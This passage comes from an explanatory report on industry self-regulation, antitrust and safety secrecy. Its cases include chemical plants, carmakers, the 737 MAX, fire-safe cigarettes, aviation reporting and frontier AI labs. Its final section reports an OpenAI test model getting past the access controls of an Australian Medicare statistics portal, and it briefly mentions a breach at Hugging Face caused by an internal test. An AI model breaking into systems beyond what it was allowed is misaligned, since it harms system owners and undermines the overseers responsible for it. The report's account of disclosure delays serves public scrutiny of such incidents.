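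### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, based on the smallest spill of each that companies had to report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release each year and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

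Companies in the programme tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and to pollute more for their size and type of production. They also improved more slowly relative to their peers, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly improvement was about 0.4. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

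The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by almost half over the period. After 1990 the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by about 2. The gap was smaller among individual plants, where the rate rose by about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing outside attention to them. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

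### Would the same companies have improved anyway?

Simply comparing members with non-members can make the programme look worse or better than it is, because companies join for different reasons. Those that join because they have trouble reducing pollution may improve slowly whatever the programme does, while those that join because they already have a clean-up plan may improve quickly without help.

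*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used instrumental variables to test whether joining Responsible Care reduced pollution. An instrument is something that affects whether a company joins but doesn't otherwise affect the result under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure in New Jersey makes joining more attractive to Dow, all its plants enter the programme, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. Researchers can then look for a change at the Louisiana plant that local conditions don't explain. The method fails if Dow responds to the New Jersey pressure by cleaning up all its plants anyway. For companies with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other instruments, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before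 Responsible Care existed.

They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated effect would cancel nearly four years of that decline. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found increases of 7% to 9% in pollution per worker, and only in some tests. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

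A company might pollute more after joining because membership brings less scrutiny. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies in the industry after the industry's crisis, but that this harm fell once Responsible Care existed. The programme seems to have protected reputations, one of its purposes, whether or not a particular member had become cleaner.

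### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years. It counts accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital, and estimates that membership prevented 2.99 of these a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

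Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that the Clean Air Act classed as hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a high share already had to install equipment to control these pollutants, so the programme's pollution code would cost them little extra. The researchers therefore expected these companies to be more willing to join for the publicity. The equipment was unlikely to prevent falls or explosions. Li and colleagues later used the same measure but expected a high share to make companies less willing to join, because those companies already had large compliance costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data supported their prediction, but the disagreement shows how much such methods depend on plausible assumptions about companies' motives.

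Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give the estimates for member plants in more detail.

| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the programme | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process accidents or violations related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

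The estimate without the programme is higher in the second row than in the first, which is impossible for real accidents because the second row covers only some of those in the first. The model estimated each row separately, from only 304 events in all, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The first two differences were significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers usually prefer.

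Before any adjustment, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The favourable result therefore depends on the claim that members ran more dangerous plants. Matching members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics produced a smaller estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. That would still be roughly 30% fewer than members would otherwise have had, a reduction Finger and Gamper-Rabindran valued at $180 million a year.

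### Why safety and pollution might differ

Managers have different reasons for preventing accidents and reducing pollution. An explosion can destroy a plant, injure its workers and lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. A company can prevent some accidents by training people better or correcting known faults, and workers have an interest in helping. But reducing routine pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned process. The law didn't limit releases of several chemicals in the register, so a company might spend a lot to reduce them and gain little.

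Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the programme helped mainly by directing executives' attention to safety. A chief executive had to sign the annual report, and at regional meetings executives from leading companies put pressure on those from companies that lagged behind. This could work for a cheap improvement that companies already wanted, but it is a weak way to make a company buy equipment it doesn't want. OSHA inspected members throughout, so the accident result also fits Short and Toffel's finding that companies keep voluntary promises better under heavy government surveillance.

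### Did outside certification help?

*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) covered Lenox's research and included a reply from Terry Yosie, who ran Responsible Care for the association. Yosie said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) reports that King later cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. Their work had suggested that self-regulation needs informed outsiders and real penalties, and certification brought in some outsiders but few penalties.

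Later studies found no clear benefit from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared changes at member and non-member plants before and after 2005. Across 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010, certification had no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period, although an unpublished 2013 version of the paper had appeared to show a reduction.

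These results don't prove that certification was useless. Even the larger sample in the 2014 draft of the accident study included only 150 serious accidents over sixteen years, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement. They also had to guess some companies' membership between 2002 and 2004 because the association refused repeated requests for its records.

The same draft found no significant benefit from membership itself between 1995 and 2010, unlike the earlier study, which covered 1988 to 2001. Perhaps Responsible Care helped most in its first years, or other companies copied its methods. The 1992 rule may also have narrowed the difference by requiring similar precautions from plants outside the programme. According to Li and colleagues, the association had recognised by 2002 that American regulation had caught up with Responsible Care.

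### Programme, register or rule?

Responsible Care is the least likely explanation for the fall in pollution. Emissions fell quickly, but the evaluations found no benefit from membership, and one found substantial harm. The register has better support as an explanation because it applied to members and non-members alike, and companies reacted to publicity about their own figures. Lenox mostly credited public pressure and more efficient production. The 1990 amendments also required stricter controls on hazardous air pollutants, but many of these took effect too late in the 1990s to have caused the early reductions. However, nobody can compare releases before and after the right-to-know law, because national records of them began with that law.

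The evidence that Responsible Care prevented accidents is stronger, at least for its early years. If the smaller estimate is right, the reduction was a worthwhile achievement for a programme without independent auditors. But every plant in the study was subject to federal safety law, and many came under the process safety rule from 1992. The estimate therefore measures what membership added to regulation and can't show how well Responsible Care would have worked in its place.

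The rule's effect is harder to measure because it covered members and non-members at the same time. That effect also depended on inspections. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, although the plant had been subject to the rule for more than a decade. The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress had created in the 1990 amendments, found that OSHA had carried out very few comprehensive process safety inspections in the preceding ten years. A binding rule with little inspection can leave companies to check themselves, much as Responsible Care did.

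Each response may also have changed the others. Companies preparing for a process safety law had a reason to improve before it took effect, and they could learn how at the association's meetings. Members also had to advise suppliers and customers on safety, so some benefits would have reached non-members and made the programme look less effective in comparisons of members with non-members. King and Lenox could test the industry's claims about pollution only because the right-to-know law had made companies publish data on their releases, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

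## How does concentration change the answer?

Fifty railway companies voted on the standard coupler in 1890, while four companies made nearly all American cars in the 1960s. A handful of companies can usually agree faster than fifty, but they may also agree to delay a safety measure.

### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups can more easily act in their common interest in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose, with invented figures, that a common standard would save an industry 100 in accident losses and cost 30 to develop. If there are three equal companies, each would gain about 33, so any one of them would be better off paying the whole cost than going without the standard. If there are twenty, each would gain only 5, and none would pay alone. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to leave it to the others.

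In this example, a company will pay for the standard alone if it expects more than 30% of the benefit, so one with 40% of the market would develop it even if sixty small competitors contributed nothing. Small groups also notice cheating more easily. Four companies form six pairs that have to trust each other, while forty form 780.

Companies have a further reason to watch one another if they share the damage from an accident, as the utilities that founded INPO believed they did. But companies in an industry with few competitors don't necessarily share that damage. Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners. In 2019, when regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, Boeing's deliveries fell to 380 aircraft from 806 the year before, while Airbus's rose to 863 from 800.

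Olson's arithmetic applies equally to lobbying for delay. If putting off a rule would save three companies a total of 100, split equally, and lobbying costs 30, any one of them would pay for the lobbying alone. Concentration makes it easier for the industry to organise, but no easier for the public.

Olson also noticed that companies want different things from their rivals in politics and in the market. A lobbying group welcomes new members because they share the cost of lobbying for a law that would benefit them even if they didn't join. A group that restricts output wants few competitors but needs all of them to join, since any company that stays out can take the others' customers.

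### The carmakers' smog agreement

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. The federal government encouraged them to work together, but in January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. It alleged that they had conspired for sixteen years to hold back pollution controls. The charge made front-page news across the country, according to Pop History Dig.

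TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes the main allegations. Carmakers fitted all their 1963 models with a $5 to $10 device that fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. The government claimed that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. The carmakers had also said that they couldn't fit new exhaust controls to all their 1966 models, but changed their minds after California approved outside companies' devices, which they might otherwise have had to buy. The government also accused them of using the patent agreement to limit what they would pay outsiders for inventions.

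The carmakers denied all this, and Chrysler said that the charges would discourage the joint research the government wanted. No court ever settled the question. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) records that a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone. In later private lawsuits, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The best evidence against the companies is their sudden change of mind about the 1966 models, which suggests that a regulator who relied only on their engineers would have got the wrong answer.

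The parties settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. Los Angeles County, New York State and others asked to join the case, mostly because they wanted damages, but the judge turned them down and approved the decree in October 1969. The companies admitted nothing. The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

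In August 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let restrictions in the decree lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group Ralph Nader helped found, challenged the agreement in court. The judge set it aside because the department had not explained it publicly or invited comments, both of which a law on antitrust settlements required.

The District Court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was looser than the original decree and expired after five years. It let the companies do research together and send regulators joint statements. But they still could not agree to delay a device or to stop one another from giving a regulator a separate opinion.

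### Boeing certifies its own work

Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners. The FAA, which certifies them, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design, and federal law lets it delegate some of this work to the manufacturer's employees. During the certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and paid the people who checked its designs on the government's behalf. The FAA, Boeing and Congress had all accepted this arrangement. On 5 October 2018, President Trump signed a law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

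The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing made it much more powerful during development. FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about that change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

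A House committee investigated and reported in September 2020. Its evidence included a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived potential undue pressure. Relatives of the dead took photographs to hearings, met officials and lobbied for a stronger law. Two of the most active were the parents of Samya Stumo, who died in Ethiopia and was Nader's great-niece.

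Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated safety work, forbids managers from interfering with them, and makes manufacturers disclose critical information about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates approval of certain critical new features, it must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about them.

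The families kept reminding legislators of the second crash throughout the 21 months between it and the law, though two crashes and a congressional investigation might have produced a reform without them. They did not end delegation, because the FAA still needed Boeing's engineers. They also could not protect everything they had won. The 2020 law set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. In December 2022 Congress exempted two later versions of the MAX over many families' objections, though it required Boeing to make other safety improvements.

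### How concentrated is frontier AI?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead frontier AI development in late 2026, and Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also compete. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Anthropic's best model 58 on its general index in late September and OpenAI's best model 53 earlier that month. Few other companies can afford to train such systems, so an agreement among the five companies' chief executives could cover most of the leading models.

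It would not cover the models just behind them. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Xiaomi said in September that its best open model scored 46 on the same index. Epoch AI (May 2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lag the frontier by four months.

This limits what an agreement to slow down can achieve. If the leaders cut their pace to a fraction *s* of its normal rate while their followers continue as before, a lag of *L* months disappears after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. With a four-month lag, the followers would catch up in eight months if the leaders worked at half speed, and in four months if they stopped. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would slow down too. But a few American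 companies can't control the pace of AI for long by themselves.

They can do more about accidents in their own laboratories. Better containment of OpenAI's internal test would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, regardless of what Xiaomi was doing. A standard for securing internal tests could therefore work with only a few members, while a limit on the abilities of publicly available models would have to include Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a comment in China Daily, a state newspaper, that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

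### The cartel charge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on frontier developers to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed that day, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Amodei wanted the American government to mediate their discussions, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

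Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, answered the next day in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He called the leading labs "a cartel by any other name". He accepted that AI is dangerous and needs rules, but objected to a few companies in one country deciding the safety standards and the speed of progress.

Gomez gave two precedents. In 1975 the SEC gave three credit-rating agencies a special status without publishing criteria for others to earn it. By his account there were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were so complex and critical to safety that manufacturers had to control who sold and repaired them. Cohere competes with the companies he was criticising, so he had a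 commercial reason to object, but a small competitor is also well placed to notice when a safety rule would shut it out.

The labs' public replies dealt with the law more than with the charge of exclusion. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he also said AI progress would still be rapid but slower than it could be, because safety work has significant costs. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with access like an employee's. That would help outsiders check whether a lab follows a standard but wouldn't give them a part in writing it.

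By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Such a cartel is unlikely to hold together. *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) points to the intense rivalry between technology executives and to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who did not want to join one. Zuckerberg is the holdout in Olson's theory, since Meta could gain customers while the others slowed down.

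Four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, arguing that an agreement to progress more slowly would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that safety may require a slower pace but want each company to be responsible for its own conduct. The plaintiffs cite public praise for a rival's essay, which is weak evidence of a deal, but they also cite a statement about competitive pressure that leading labs signed in July. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. That ruling doesn't establish whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

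### What can competitors agree on?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety may not count as such a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work.

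An agreement about the pace of AI is therefore risky. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat one as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing protections for joint research cover only part of it. Exchanging information about dangers is much safer. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using a 2014 statement as a model, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The same reasoning could cover flaws in AI models, incident reports and defenses against attacks. It would be much harder to apply to release dates or spending on training, because companies compete on these.

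American officials have been unwilling to go further. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern, and his department was considering new guidance. It was already working with the FTC to update their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, the EU's competition chief took a similar view to Ferguson's, saying that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

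Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. The Chamber is a business lobby, so one might have expected its panel to be more sympathetic. One expert said industries had long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Guidance shows companies how federal agencies intend to enforce the law, but it can't stop customers from suing, as the four subscribers did.

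The labs can therefore reach technical agreement on tests, incident reports and security without waiting for a new law. But a collective limit on how fast they develop AI probably needs government action first, even if every chief executive supports it.

### When a few companies can agree first

A small industry is a good candidate for putting agreement before public campaigns if its members control most of the hazard and all expect to suffer from one member's accident. American nuclear utilities met both conditions. Frontier AI developers meet them only in part, because open-weight models are close behind theirs in capability and a customer who loses confidence in one lab can switch to another. The subject of the agreement also matters, because competitors can help one another measure a danger, but once they agree on dates, each can use the others as an excuse to wait.

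An early agreement among a few companies is also much safer if outsiders can do four things:

- **Offer another solution.** California learned that carmakers could fit exhaust controls sooner because other companies had built some. An AI standard should let smaller developers and independent researchers propose their own tests.
- **Hear from companies that disagree.** The carmakers' decree protected each company's right to give regulators its own view, which a joint committee might otherwise have hidden.
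- **Check the work with their own experts.** The FAA depended on Boeing for much of its knowledge of the MAX. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told Huamani and Chan that audits of AI labs would remain "company-controlled" until the labs had settled and published their commitments.
- **Reopen the agreement.** The Center for Auto Safety could do this because the law required public comment. The MAX families had no such procedure and needed an act of Congress.

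Antitrust law gives outsiders a weak version of the last power, because a court can stop an agreement that harms competition but can't write a better safety standard to replace it.

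## How does secrecy change the answer?

Outsiders can't challenge an agreement between companies if they know too little to judge it. Sometimes a company or an agency has hidden the hazard or the fact that a remedy exists. Organisations also keep reports of mistakes confidential so that people will keep reporting them, and in aviation this has probably saved lives.

### An accident study that stayed in the files

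In 1957 Congress was deciding how much nuclear companies should have to pay after an accident, because insurers would not cover the whole risk. The AEC published a study, WASH-740, of what a major reactor accident could do. According to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, in the worst case up to 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured and property damage would reach $7 billion. Congress then limited total compensation for an accident to $560 million, most of it paid by the government. That limit was 8% of the property damage in the worst case.

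By 1964 companies were planning much larger reactors, and the limit would soon need renewing. The AEC asked the same laboratory, Brookhaven, to update its figures. The new worst case was 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC didn't publish the update. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the damage might be substantially greater than the 1957 estimate, but gave no numbers. Congress renewed the limit that year. The AEC released the papers only in 1973, after a lawyer for its critics threatened to sue.

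The AEC had reason to worry that many readers would take 45,000 deaths as a prediction. The figures assumed that nearly everything had gone wrong, and Environment & Society Portal notes that the study didn't properly calculate how likely this was. But the AEC could have published the figures with that warning, and it didn't begin a full study of the odds until 1972.

Keeping the update secret weakened both technical agreement and public advocacy. Engineers outside the AEC and its contractors couldn't check whether the safety rules suited the larger reactors. People living near a proposed plant couldn't know that the government's worst-case estimate had grown thirteenfold.

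### The cigarette that could have gone out by itself

Tobacco companies concealed how much they knew about preventing cigarette fires, though nobody could hide that cigarettes start them. *“Fire Safer” Cigarettes* (Alpert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) reports that cigarettes started about 31,200 fires in the United States in 2001, killing 830 civilians.

A cigarette dropped on a sofa keeps burning and may set fire to the stuffing. Manufacturers can make this less likely by putting thin bands of less porous paper around the cigarette. When the burning tip reaches a band, it gets less air and tends to go out unless someone is drawing on the cigarette.

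Andrew McGuire, a consumer advocate, began a national campaign for such cigarettes in the 1970s. In 1979 Congressman Joseph Moakley introduced a bill to let the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulate them, after a cigarette fire in his Massachusetts district killed five children and their parents. The commission needed a law because Congress had voted in 1972 and again in 1976 to bar it from dealing with tobacco, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation recounts.

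Manufacturers said that a safer cigarette was technically impossible, that smokers would reject it and that its smoke might be more poisonous. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a fifteen-member study group, with four members from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby. The group reported in 1987 that a safer cigarette was technically feasible and might be economically feasible too.

In the 1980s Philip Morris ran a programme called Project Hamlet, named after an office joke about whether "to burn or not to burn". Geoffrey Ferris Wayne, a tobacco researcher, writes in his encyclopedia entry *Fire Safety* that the project produced a safer cigarette that smokers would accept. *Time to legislate for fire-safe cigarettes in Australia* (Chapman and Balmain, 2004) cites a company document of April 1987, "Hamlet Test", as evidence that Philip Morris's own market research had found that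 smokers would accept it.

The industry seems to have stayed silent mainly for legal reasons. In 1983 a British American Tobacco official wrote that the Tobacco Institute had decided not to work actively on self-extinguishing cigarettes "for product liability reasons". If one brand went out by itself, burn victims could ask a court why the others didn't. Grain companies had avoided a precise rule on dust for a similar reason.

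### Did the secret cause the delay?

Secrecy explains only part of the delay. After 1987 everyone in Congress could read that a safer cigarette was feasible, but the country's first rule, New York's, did not take effect until seventeen years later.

Some of those years were spent on a technical problem. Even if inspectors knew that a company could make a safer cigarette, they still needed a way to recognise one. In 1990 Congress ordered NIST, the federal measurement laboratory, to develop a test, which it published in 1993. In the version New York adopted, a technician places a lit cigarette on ten layers of filter paper, out of any draught, and watches whether it burns to the end. The technician tests 40 cigarettes this way, and the brand passes if no more than ten burn their full length.

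Politics took up much of the rest. Congress had paid for a test but gave no agency the power to use it. Tobacco companies gave generous grants to fire departments and fire safety groups, which might otherwise have been the campaigners' most respected allies. *From strange bedfellows to natural allies*, a study of the industry's documents, describes how the industry courted firefighters' unions and promoted "diversionary" science. New York passed its law in August 2000, and the rule took effect on 28 June 2004, about a year late.

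The hidden market research mattered most in this last stage, when the argument had moved from whether the cigarettes could be made to whether people would buy them. An association of New York convenience stores suggested that sales might fall by 40% and that 17,700 jobs might be lost. Alpert and colleagues compared the first five months under the rule with the same months a year earlier and found no change in sales. In their laboratory tests of five brands, an average of 10% of the New York cigarettes burned to the end, compared with 99.8% of the same brands bought in Massachusetts and California. One New York brand reached 30%, which would have been too high to pass. Of 19 toxic substances in the smoke, five were slightly higher in the New York cigarettes and 14 were no different.

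Philip Morris had one piece of contrary evidence, having reported more complaints and fewer purchases after it put banded paper on its Merit brand in 2000. But Merit was a poor test of a rule covering all brands, because smokers who disliked it could easily switch to another. Merit was also less safe than the rule required, since 73% of its cigarettes burned to the end in a test that Chapman and Balmain cite.

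By 2011 every state had a similar law, according to *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*. It is less certain whether the laws reduced deaths. *The Impact of Reduced Fire Risk Cigarettes Regulation on Residential Fire Incidents* describes several studies that found fewer fires or deaths, and a study of all fifty states that found no significant effect. Fire deaths were already falling as people smoked less and bought smoke alarms, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

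*To burn or not to burn* (McGuire, 2005) credits nearly thirty years of advocacy for the result. McGuire's campaign began before any public test existed, and it won the government research that produced one. So campaigners could make progress without knowing what Philip Morris knew. But they could not easily answer the company's claims about what was possible, and Congress used three years of public research to establish something the manufacturers were already working on.

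### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 it handed the work to NASA, under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System. A report goes through these steps:

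1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes what happened on a form that has a detachable strip for the sender's name.
2. Analysts working for NASA read the report and may telephone the sender with questions.
3. They return the strip to the sender as proof of having reported, and remove details that could identify anyone.
4. If the danger looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA, the airline or the airport.
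5. NASA adds the anonymous account to a database that anybody can search.

The immunity is limited. The FAA may not use the report as evidence, but it can still investigate if it learns of the mistake another way. If it finds a violation, it will waive the fine or suspension for someone who reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has no other violation in the previous five years. None of this protection covers accidents or crimes.

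The system has received roughly two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a sender's identity. The reports are more useful for learning that a kind of mistake exists. Nobody can calculate from them how often it happens, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are writing in.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, the joint team that the FAA credits with much of the fall in fatal accidents, works with data that is less public. Its members rank possible remedies by how much risk each would remove, and agree to adopt the best of them. Since 2007 they have also been able to use flight recordings and crew reports that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, pools from many airlines. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't see a named competitor's record. The FAA has agreed not to use the pooled data for punishment, and federal law lets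 it refuse to publish safety information that airlines volunteer.

Both systems have failed to prevent accidents that their data might have predicted. After the first 737 MAX crash, several American pilots complained about the aircraft to NASA's system, including one who said its manual explained too little. Reporters found these complaints in the public database only after the second crash. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in a little over three years, including 85 times when they came extremely close. The FAA already had this information, but most of it wasn't available to outsiders, who might have asked why the helicopter route was still open.

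### Campaigners ask for INPO's reports

INPO relied on frankness in much the same way but published far less. Besides rating plants, it studied accidents and faults across the industry and wrote reports on their causes. It gave these reports to the NRC on condition that the NRC keep them private. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of Public Citizen, asked for copies under the Freedom of Information Act.

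The Act lets an agency withhold commercial information that is "confidential". Under a test that courts had used since 1974, information qualified if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause substantial harm to a company's competitive position. The NRC said utilities would stop speaking openly. Critical Mass replied that the NRC could legally demand the reports, so it would lose nothing by releasing them.

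In 1992 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled seven to four for the NRC. The majority held that an agency may withhold information a company gives voluntarily if the company wouldn't normally release it to the public. The judges thought that companies might be less candid if the NRC demanded reports. They kept the 1974 test for information that companies had to provide. Critical Mass had warned that agencies and companies might arrange for reports to be "voluntary" to keep them secret. The majority answered that the Act didn't oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public.

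Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the next year, wrote the dissent. She thought a court should examine whether disclosure would do harm, and that the majority had instead based the decision on the provider's own habits.

The law has since moved further towards secrecy. In 2019, the Supreme Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request to know how much each shop received from the government's food stamp programme. Information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, even if the owner had to provide it. In 2016, however, Congress had told agencies to withhold a document only if they could foresee harm from releasing it. In 2022 another federal appeals court held that, for commercial information,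 this means harm to the company's commercial interests, so some requests may still succeed.

Critical Mass and the NRC were both partly right. INPO's reports may well have been more candid because they were private, and the NRC, which had the power to close a plant, could read them. But the public had to trust the NRC's judgment of what the reports showed. An AI developer that volunteers test results to a federal agency today could expect at least as much protection from disclosure, and the agency might have no power to act on what it learns.

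### How long did AI incidents stay hidden?

In June 2026, while researching medical spending for an internal test, an OpenAI model with fewer safeguards than the public versions got past the access controls of a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal holds figures on health care use, not patient records, and OpenAI says it found no sign that the model saw any patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

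| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The prime minister tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

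For the first 54 days, the silence came more from ignorance than secrecy. The Australian government hadn't noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI found it only while searching through billions of test and training runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion and hadn't told Australia. It then wrote to an address meant for tips from the public. The government took another two weeks to tell its citizens. It had some reason to wait, since its staff had to confirm and repair the weakness, but the messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

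Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also identified the other bodies involved (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

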